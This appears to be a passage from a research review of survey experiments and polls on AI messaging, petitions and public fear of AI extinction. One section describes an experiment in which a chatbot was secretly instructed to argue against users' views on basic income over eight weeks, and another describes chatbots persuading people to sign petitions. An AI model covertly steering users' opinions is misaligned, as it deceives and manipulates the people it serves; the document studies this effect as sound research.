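- The pessimistic statement, a present-harm narrative, predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the gains going to "tech tycoons". The politician promised to protect workers.
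- The balanced statement called the impact uncertain, listed both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

Before they could continue, readers had to pick the two correct descriptions of their statement from a list of five.

All participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and which of nine policies they preferred. They could also offer to sign one of three Change.org petitions. These closely followed the statements and asked leaders to promote the technology, to protect workers from it, or to do both. Battiston and colleagues call the first two petitions extreme, but neither is radical. The pessimistic one asks for "a fair and just transition" rather than a halt to AI.

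### Effects in each country

In the control group, 64 percent wanted policymakers to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how far each statement moved these figures, in percentage points. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Sample | Statement | Wants intervention | Would sign any petition | Would sign optimistic petition | Would sign pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
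| All | Optimistic | −2.6* | −3.0* | −1.3 | −2.3* |
| | Balanced | +4.0* | −3.5* | −3.4* | −1.4 |
| | Pessimistic | +6.7* | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| United States | Optimistic | −5.7* | −5.1* | −0.9 | −5.2* |
| | Balanced | +2.8 | −5.1* | −3.4* | −4.4* |
| | Pessimistic | +6.3* | +2.4 | −1.6 | +2.2 |
| Germany | Optimistic | −2.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +1.0 |
| | Balanced | +0.3 | −2.2 | −3.9* | +1.5 |
| | Pessimistic | +2.7 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
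| Italy | Optimistic | +0.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| | Balanced | +8.5* | −3.0 | −3.1* | −0.9 |
| | Pessimistic | +10.8* | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Across the whole sample, opinions on intervention moved in the directions the researchers expected. The effect of the optimistic statement is the least certain, because a test that didn't adjust for people's traits gave p = 0.095. Support for specific policies followed the messages less closely. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, redistribution and education. The control group read nothing, so thinking about AI for a minute could alone explain this.

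Opinion and action diverged most clearly in response to the balanced statement, which raised demand for intervention by 4 points but lowered willingness to sign a petition by 3.5 points.

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces "mobilization potential", which is too broad. The pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign in either direction, although messages about jobs had come first in the American message-ranking test of October 2025. Its estimated effect was a rise of 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.7 to +3.3.

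The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign in all three countries, but only the declines in the United States are statistically significant on their own. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries. This is plausible for overall willingness to sign, where the gaps are well within the margin of error, but less convincing for the pessimistic petition. After the optimistic statement, support for that petition fell by 5.2 points in the United States and rose by 1.0 in Germany, a gap of 6.2 points with a margin of error of about 4.3. Because the table allows many such comparisons, this gap could be due to chance.

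### What the fall in polarisation means

Battiston and colleagues measured polarisation as

4 × *O* × *P*,

where *O* and *P* are the shares of willing signers who chose the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. The index is 1 if they split evenly between these two petitions and 0 if nobody chooses one of them. In the control group, 12 percent of respondents chose the optimistic petition, 17 percent the pessimistic one and 16 percent the balanced one, so the index was

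4 × (12 / 45) × (17 / 45) ≈ 0.40.

Applying the effects in the table for the balanced statement gives

4 × (8.6 / 41.5) × (15.6 / 41.5) ≈ 0.31.

This is close to the 0.095 fall the researchers report. The index fell by 0.037 after the optimistic statement and rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

The index fell mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the optimistic petition, and many of those who turned away from it seem to have signed nothing rather than move to the middle ground. The balanced statement raised the share of respondents choosing the balanced petition by only 1.3 points, which was not significant.

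### Readers who dropped out

The preregistration, Battiston and colleagues' *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), set a target of 2,900 people per group. The control group ended up with 3,304, and the other three had between 2,650 and 2,773, or 16 to 20 percent fewer than the control group. Some readers quit when they reached the questions about the statement, which the control group was not asked. Those who quit tended to be younger, poorer and less educated.

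If these people were also keener to sign petitions, losing them would lower the figures in all three statement groups. To produce a fall of 3 points when 18 percent leave, they would need to be keener than the others by

3 / 0.18 ≈ 17 points.

That is a large gap, and the results were slightly stronger when the researchers reweighted the groups to match the control group on age, gender, education, income and employment. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a habit of saying yes to whatever a survey offers. If drop-out caused the whole fall, the optimistic and balanced statements had roughly no effect, and the pessimistic one raised willingness to sign by about 4 points.

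Comparing the statements with each other is safer because all three groups had to answer the same kind of questions. People who read the pessimistic statement were about 4 points more willing to sign than people who read either of the others.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without people who had made several mistakes on the questions. The effects roughly doubled, so the researchers suggest that their main results may be a lower bound. But the exclusion removed about a third of the people who had read a statement and nobody from the control group, much like the 30-second rule in the Georgia State experiment.

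### Why people might agree and not sign

Battiston and colleagues argue that the statements weakened people's existing beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view beforehand. They think this helps explain why politicians rarely campaign on AI, since parties look for issues that divide voters and nobody yet knows who will win or lose from the technology.

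Uncertainty could especially explain the balanced statement's effect, since people read in its first sentence that the impact of AI is uncertain. After reading good arguments on both sides, someone may want politicians to deal with the matter but not want to put their own name to a position. But most people seem to have a view. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, only 17 percent of respondents were highly uncertain about AI's economic effects, while 71 percent saw AI as mainly replacing workers' skills or mainly complementing them.

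There are other possible explanations:

- **A poor match between statement and petition.** The optimistic statement made people more likely to argue that markets should be left alone, by 8.3 points, but all three petitions asked politicians to do something. This can't explain the balanced statement's effect, because its readers wanted more intervention.
- **A promise already made.** Each politician promised the policies that the matching petition demanded, so some readers may have felt that signing was unnecessary. The pessimistic statement included such a promise too, so alarm about jobs would have to have offset it.
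- **Fatigue.** People who read a statement had more work to do than the control group. But the pessimistic group did the same work and was no less willing to sign.

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, showed about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States a scenario in which AI either replaced workers or created jobs. Those who read about replacement were less willing to engage politically with AI's future development, whereas in the three-country experiment, people who read the pessimistic statement were the more willing group.

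One study asked about engagement in general, while the other offered a particular petition. The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, which may have made political action seem worthwhile. Granulo and his co-authors did not test the psychological mechanism, but this explanation fits their recommendation, in the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, to tell people that democratic choices can shape AI's effects on work.

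### Changing minds and getting signatures

None of the three politicians asked anyone to sign anything. Messages that do ask can have much larger effects, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Chatbots talked to British adults for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, electoral reform and facial recognition. Compared with chats about a neutral subject, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in a first study of 8,000 people and by 19.7 points in a second of 9,950.

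The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign (+16.2 points). Helping them plan when and how they would act increased signing more (+21.2), and combining all the strategies increased it most (+23.7). Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who already had.

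Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated, but the correlations they report are weak evidence for this. They were 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, even the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to +0.5. The reversal for factual information is better evidence that a campaigner can't choose the best call to action from opinion scores.

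### How a survey petition differs from politics

About 43 percent of the people in the three-country experiment said they would sign a petition, but only 320, or 2.8 percent of the sample, signed on Change.org. That is roughly one in 15 of those who had said yes. Some may have lost interest because the link came at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show it right after the question, but the polling company didn't allow this.

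The table therefore shows how the statements affected people's stated willingness to sign. The researchers had planned to match signatures to questionnaires by timing, but they couldn't trace the signatures to the statements people had read. Even perfect tracing would not have helped much. If a statement reduced real signatures by the same proportion as stated willingness, the signing rate would fall from about 2.8 to 2.6 percent. A study would need more than 100,000 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop.

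Signing a real petition in a survey is still an unusually easy political act, because the researchers pay participants, choose the cause and show them the petition. Battiston and colleagues also added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about being identified. They calculate that the same signing rate across the US population would produce 6.8 million signatures, but this assumes that everyone in the country would see the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their seven-minute conversations may also be hard to arrange outside a paid survey.

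Campaigns against extinction risk ask for more. In *How You Can Help*, ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, asks supporters to email, write to or call their elected representatives. It also offers small tasks for people who can spare five minutes a week. Supporters have to find the campaign first and then keep taking part without pay.

### Could extinction warnings reduce participation?

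The balanced statement shows that a message about AI can raise agreement while lowering willingness to act, unless drop-out caused the fall. An extinction warning could do the same. It might convince people that governments should regulate AI but leave them unsure what to believe, or convinced that nothing they do will matter. A poll on regulation alone would show the rise in support but miss the fall in willingness to act.

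No study has shown this for extinction narratives, and the little evidence available points slightly the other way. The articles in Roniger's experiment made people a little more inclined to read and talk about AI's risks, although these were intentions, not actions. Hackenburg and colleagues included a petition about stopping the risk of nuclear war, and their results were fairly consistent across petitions, so a catastrophic subject doesn't seem to prevent people from signing. The petition results that Hoes and Gilardi left out of their article would be more direct evidence.

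## Weaknesses the experiments share

The experiments on AI messages vary in topic, country and length of text, but in most of them researchers pay people to read something online and question them immediately afterwards.

| Study | Sample | Message | Control group saw | Main outcomes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, US and UK | Five headlines | Nothing | AI's risks and benefits | Minutes |
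| Georgia State | 3,036, US | Article of about 400 words | Definition of AI | AI's impact, development, regulation | Minutes |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936, US | One or two sentences, with or without pictures | Definition of AI | Support for AI | Minutes |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142, US | One paragraph | Nothing | AI and the environment, policy, purchases | Minutes |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200, US | Article | No risk article | Extinction risk, regulation, pause | Minutes |
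| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418, US, Germany and Italy | Politician's statement | Nothing | Intervention, petitions | Minutes |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | 862 and 868, Germany | News article (first experiment); news article, then a chat with a bot (second) | No control group | Trust in AI | Minutes |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063, US | 18 short messages | No control group | Most and least compelling message | None |

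### Answers given minutes after the message

Because framing effects usually fade, a measurement taken minutes after a message probably overstates its lasting effect.

A side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives some idea of how much of a change in opinion lasts. Paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly presented either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable chatbot moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60 percent of the original. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.08, so the effect could have faded almost completely or not at all.

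Researchers have good practical reasons to measure effects immediately. A message that has no effect after five minutes is unlikely to have much after three weeks, so a quick test can screen out weak messages cheaply. Follow-ups also lose respondents; in the social media experiment, the number fell from 2,922 to 2,504. And sometimes the immediate effect is the one that matters, as when a petition appears directly below a video.

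### Messages people would have skipped

Outside a paid survey, most people never see a given article, and many who see the headline don't open it. If an article moves its readers by 0.4 standard deviations but only 5 percent of the public read it, average opinion moves by

0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

Velez and colleagues compared persuasion in a survey with persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot with the features of commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, in August 2026, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

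- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do so only when the subject fitted naturally, in a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
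- The remaining 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot and had a survey conversation about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect corresponds to roughly 1 percentage point of support and the overt effect to roughly 21.

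The gap exists partly because many people never received the message. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen a basic income mentioned. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw a basic income mentioned.

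Missed messages account for only part of the difference, though. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If they affected nobody else, the effect on those people was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07,

which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

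The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about a basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt group. Timing probably mattered too. The overt group answered immediately after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks before. Among those with a suitable opening in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was 0.14, or two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers selected this group afterwards by its behaviour, so the comparison is not randomised, but it suggests that both the delay and the more realistic setting contributed to the tenfold gap.

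Dividing every framing effect in the table by ten would be a mistake, partly because the topics differ. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, it has some support in both parties, and it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. Views on AI extinction may be firmer among people who have followed the news, and the subject may come up more or less often. Basic income is also a policy, whereas many of the AI experiments asked about beliefs.

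The difference in medium limits the comparison even more. A covert chatbot has to wait for a relevant conversation and avoid raising suspicion, while a newspaper can put an extinction headline on its front page and a campaigner can argue openly in a ten-minute video. The chatbot experiment shows that people can encounter little of a message in ordinary use, but it can't show how many would notice the headline or finish the video.

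Survey experiments are still a sensible way to find out how a message affects the people who read it, but predicting its effect on the public requires a separate estimate of how many people will read it.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Someone who reads five headlines about AI catastrophe and is then asked how likely such a catastrophe is can guess what the study is about. If they give the answer they think the researchers want, the headlines will seem to have changed their view when they haven't. Researchers call this a demand effect, and it would usually exaggerate the effect of the framing.

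Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether respondents give the answers they think researchers want. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, including one on how news coverage framed a white supremacist rally. Some respondents received a hint about the experiment's purpose, and others an explicit statement of the hypothesis. In one version, different groups heard opposite predictions. On average, none of this changed the effects of the experimental messages. Paying people to give the expected answer changed them only in some cases.

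Other evidence also suggests that experimenter demand effects are modest. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks, and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design can normally deal with it.

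A bias of 0.13 would still matter for the weakest AI messages. The hopeful and frightening sentences that Bingaman and colleagues tested left people only 0.17 standard deviations apart. The same bias would matter much less for an effect of 0.4.

The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a less reassuring possibility, that demand effects are small because respondents don't read closely enough to notice the hints. Inattention would then be the larger problem, and it normally makes a message look less effective than it is. But this explanation is less plausible where a message has a large effect, because those respondents must have read it and could also have noticed its purpose.

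In the overt conversation about a basic income, for example, participants rated the chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them than the one that talked about autumn, by 1.55 standard deviations. Some of the 0.36 shift could be politeness towards a persistent chatbot, though the earlier studies make it unlikely that most of it is.

### Paid volunteers

Most of the samples in the table were made up of people who had signed up to take paid surveys. They may use AI more than other people, and matching the sample to the census on age or education doesn't necessarily correct for that.

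This biases the estimated effect only if the message works differently on people who join panels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning moves regular AI users by 0.1 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.3. In a country where half the people use AI regularly, the average effect is 0.20. On a panel where 80 percent do, it is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

If regular users responded more strongly than others, the panel would exaggerate the effect instead. Practice at taking surveys could also reduce the measured effect. Mummolo and Peterson cite studies in which treatments had smaller effects on experienced participants than on newcomers.

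Researchers often describe their samples as better than they are. Brodeur and colleagues' abstract calls their sample representative of the United States, but they recruited it from Prolific users who were fluent in English and had an approval rating of at least 80 out of 100. Tahaei and colleagues are also concerned that researchers who run AI surveys rarely consult the kind of people they study. In 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed, participants gave no feedback while the researchers were designing the study. Questions about "AI" or "regulation" may therefore mean different things to researchers and participants.

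Recruiting people outside survey panels doesn't remove self-selection. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three states, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. About 52 percent of the people they randomised were Democrats, compared with 39 percent of registered voters in those states. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair with either recruitment method, and panels are far cheaper.

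### Several arguments in one text

The risk article in the Georgia State experiment covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. It lowered support for developing AI, but nobody can tell which of these subjects caused the drop. A campaigner who used only one of its arguments should expect a smaller effect.

Bundling can also make the effects of good and bad news hard to compare. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, only the negative text about energy use clearly changed views of AI's impact on humanity. Bad news may affect people's broader views more than good news does. The difference may also arise because the positive text was only about buildings while the negative one was about AI in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

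Testing a whole article is reasonable if the question is whether to publish it, since real articles combine arguments. To find out which arguments work, researchers can include or leave out each one at random. Four arguments make 16 possible versions, but half of the respondents see each argument, so everyone's answers help estimate all four effects.

### Control groups that read nothing

When the control group reads nothing, the measured effect of a message includes the effect of thinking about AI for a minute. Brodeur and colleagues found a sign of this when all four of their texts, whether good news or bad, lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment by about 4 to 5 points. Presumably, reading any facts on the subject reminded people how little they knew.

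The direction of the bias depends on whether thinking about AI raises or lowers support. Suppose it lowers support by 0.1 points whatever the text says, while the content of a benefit article raises support by 0.4 points and the content of a risk article lowers it by 0.4. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the benefit article would show 0.3 points more support and readers of the risk article 0.5 points less. Researchers might conclude that bad news has a larger effect, although the content of the two articles changed support by the same amount.

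The basic income experiment dealt with a similar problem by having its control group talk to a chatbot about autumn, so that both groups had just talked to a chatbot. An AI study could do the same by giving its control group a neutral article. But campaigners have a reason to prefer a control group that reads nothing, because it resembles the people their campaign doesn't reach. A study with both kinds of control group could measure both the effect of the message's content and the effect of reading the message compared with reading nothing.

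### People who have already heard the warnings

Even when a control group reads nothing in the survey, its members have usually read or heard something about AI already. All but one of the studies in the table took place after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, so they measure the effect of one more message, which may be much smaller than the effect of the warnings as a whole.

With invented numbers, suppose an extinction warning raises worry by 0.3 standard deviations the first time someone hears it and does nothing after that. If 60 percent of the sample have heard it before, the experiment will find an average effect of

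0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

The same experiment would find an effect of 0.3 in a country where nobody had heard the warning. A weak effect can therefore mean either that a message doesn't change people's views or that it had already changed them before the experiment.

People who already see AI as dangerous also have less room to move up the scale. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 2,519 Americans from October 2025, 34.7 percent thought AI was very or extremely risky for the average American, and a larger share thought it was that risky for society.

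News coverage can also affect how messages rank. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues heard participants repeatedly mention Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers whose deaths had been in the news in stories about chatbots. Messages about children may have done well partly because these stories had made the danger familiar. The researchers similarly suspect that security worries raised the scores of messages about weapons of mass destruction.

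The experiments measure the effect of one more message on people who had already seen the news about AI. A campaign starting now needs to know that effect, because its audience will have seen the news too, but it doesn't measure how much the warnings of 2023 changed public opinion.

### How many people a test needs

Most of these studies had too few participants to separate the effects of argument, messenger and order of presentation. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. At the 5 percent significance level, this requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance).

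With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of a standardised difference is about √(2 / *n*). To detect a difference of 0.2, a study needs

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392

people per group, or 784 in total. Brodeur and colleagues made the same calculation with a slightly more exact method and got 394.

An interaction is harder to detect. It is the amount by which one effect depends on another factor. For example, putting the extinction message last might raise worry by 0.2 standard deviations when a scientist delivers it but by only 0.1 when a company head does. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.1. Estimating it involves four group averages instead of two, so the standard error rises to √(4 / *n*), and the study needs

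*n* = 4 × 2.8² / 0.1² = 3,136

people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in total. That is 16 times the sample needed for the simple difference of 0.2. Half of the people would see each order, but having plenty of people to estimate the average effect of order doesn't mean having enough to tell whether it depends on the messenger.

Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 people in each group. With four groups of that size, the smallest interaction a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

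2.8 × √(4 / 430) ≈ 0.27.

The study was a fair test of whether a positive or negative text works, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how well the texts worked for scientists and journalists.

A large survey can be fairly inexpensive. Brodeur and colleagues paid participants 75 cents each. At that rate, paying 12,500 people would cost about $9,400 before platform fees. A longer survey, or one with a follow-up several weeks later, would cost much more.

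### Sponsors and unpublished results

Several of the message tests, including the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, come from groups that want stricter rules for AI. A sponsor can influence the evidence without anyone being dishonest, because it decides which messages to test, may spend more time improving those it likes, and has little reason to publish a test that taught it nothing useful. Published tests therefore tend to feature messages that suit the sponsor and seem to work.

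But knowing who paid for a study isn't enough to predict its result. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously but found that messages about it did worst. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings don't consistently distract people from present harms, although Hoes called such worries "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that any bias she had would have favoured the opposite finding. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports work on AI risk, paid for the basic income experiment, which concluded that one feared use of AI was less effective than many people think.

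University research has its own selection problem, because striking results are easier to publish. Suppose a message's true effect is 0.1 standard deviations and many teams test it with 100 people per group. The standard error is √(2 / 100), or about 0.14, so an estimate must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every published estimate in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true effect, even if every team worked honestly.

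Researchers also decide what to measure after seeing their early results. Velez and colleagues had planned to question participants again four weeks after the final survey, but cancelled because the covert effect was so small. This saved money, but nobody knows how long the much larger effect of the overt conversation lasted. Readers can see the gap because the researchers had preregistered the follow-up and listed its cancellation among six departures from their plan. Private message tests rarely leave such a record. Campaign groups could create one by registering each test before it starts and publishing every result, including results for messages they decide not to use.

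## Attitudes that persist across wordings and over time

Polls that repeat or reword a question give a better idea of which views last than experiments that measure opinion minutes after a message. In the United States, support for AI safety rules holds up well in these polls. Belief that AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask, and few voters rank AI among their top issues.

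### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people who answer survey questions have no real view and give an answer only because an interviewer asked for one. He drew on a survey that questioned the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

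In his simplest model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers as if tossing a coin. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who give the same answer twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2.

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives *s* = 0.30, so only 30 percent would have had an opinion on the typical question. The model fitted especially well on the question of whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Answers to it changed about as much over two years as over four, as they would if people had tossed coins. Real changes of mind should add up over time.

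Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions can make people with stable views look unstable. Zaller and Feldman attributed unstable answers to people's conflicting considerations about an issue. On both accounts, a single poll question is weak evidence of what people think.

Four tests help to identify a durable attitude:

1. **Wording:** people give similar answers when pollsters phrase the question differently.
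2. **Repetition:** answers to the same question stay much the same over months or years.
3. **Spontaneous mention:** people raise the subject without a prompt.
4. **Rank:** people place it high among the issues they care about.

The last two mainly measure how much a view matters to someone, and a person can have a firm opinion about a subject they rarely think about.

Most repeated AI polls also question new people each time, so the totals can stay steady even when many individuals change sides. Researchers can track those changes with a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous survey in February and March. If both surveys included the same AI questions, researchers could compare each person's answers, as Converse did.

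### Five ways to ask about the end of humanity

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to take extinction by AI seriously ranged from 27 to 73 percent. The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and the highest from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a recurring YouGov question (2026), a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and a Yahoo News poll described in the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

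| Poll | Date | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
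| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The Yahoo figure is almost twice The Argument's, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. People could take "destroy humanity" to include a collapse that leaves survivors, which "extinction" rules out. The Argument also surveyed registered voters, while Yahoo surveyed all adults. The passage of time can't explain the gap, because general concern about AI was not falling between the two polls.

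The two September polls came about two weeks apart and differ by 10 points. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it could destroy humanity, and people can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is unlikely. Politico's 63 percent also includes 26 percent who called the risk moderate, and only 37 percent of respondents called it significant or almost certain.

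The option to be unsure also matters. In YouGov's poll, 18 percent chose "not sure", while only 2 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, the shares concerned were

- YouGov: 45 / (45 + 38) ≈ 54 percent
- Quinnipiac: 73 / (73 + 25) ≈ 74 percent.

This reduces the gap between the two polls from 28 points to 20. The remaining gap could come from the wording, six months of news, or differences between the pollsters' samples.

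CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm is much milder than extinction, so the result can't show which of the five figures is closest to the truth.

In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Slightly more, 45 percent, were concerned that AI would, even though the broader category includes AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it fits YouGov's 2023 results for nuclear weapons, where people were more concerned about a named danger.

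### The same questions since 2023

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions of AI are rare, but YouGov's question about the end of the human race allows a comparison over several years. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from YouGov's own results, the 2024 figures from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the figures for both 2025 waves from YouGov (2025).

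| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern seems to have faded after the warnings of spring 2023 and then returned. The attitude looks stable if only the first and last figures are compared, but concern has risen 9 points since late 2024. That is more than sampling error would usually produce, since the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 points.

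The national figures also combine a large rise in concern among liberals with almost no change among conservatives as a group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent by about September 2026. One possible reason is that people learn from politicians and commentators which opinions go together, as Converse argued. President Trump has dismissed extinction fears, which may have made them more acceptable to liberals.

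Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI on other repeated questions. The share expecting it to harm society rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in spring 2026. The share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by mid-2026, according to SmarterArticles' summary of Pew Research Center surveys. In Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. Since several pollsters found a rise, it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

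Workers' answers about their own jobs have changed much less. The share who told YouGov they were concerned that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours was 35 percent in July 2023, 35 percent in June 2025 and 36 percent in spring 2026. It may have dipped in late 2024, when 72 percent were not concerned, according to MarketingProfs. But the share who told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, then rose to 41 percent in 2026. The industry answers probably moved more because workers know whether they are worried about their own job but have to guess what will happen to a whole industry.

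Evidence from Britain is thinner. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from November 2023, 18 percent said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50 percent thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. Both figures were essentially the same as in an earlier survey, even though the government was hosting a summit on AI safety that week. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern. Even so, about half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

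### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, robots or computers. The share who were aware rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest wave.

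If each wave had 300 participants, the margin of error on the latest rise of 9 points is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 300) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But it would be wrong to say that 24 percent of the American public named AI. The participants were paid volunteers on Prolific, not a representative sample. The Observatory itself calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24 percent very meaningful by itself. It puts more weight on the upward trend.

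The question also can't show how often people think about extinction unprompted, because it mentions extinction and then records whether AI is among the causes they name. Like a question about the single most likely cause, it misses people who take AI seriously but rank other dangers higher.

People bring up other worries when the subject is AI in general. In YouGov's open-ended interviews about AI with UK residents, 32 percent raised misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26 percent raised ethics, fairness and social impact.

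### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Public First began interviewing for Politico on 13 September.

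SmarterArticles, which gives this timeline, writes that the week "did move the numbers". The Politico poll can't show a change, because it measured opinion only once. Comparing its 63 percent with Yahoo's 53 percent from the previous October can't show one either, because the two polls asked different questions.

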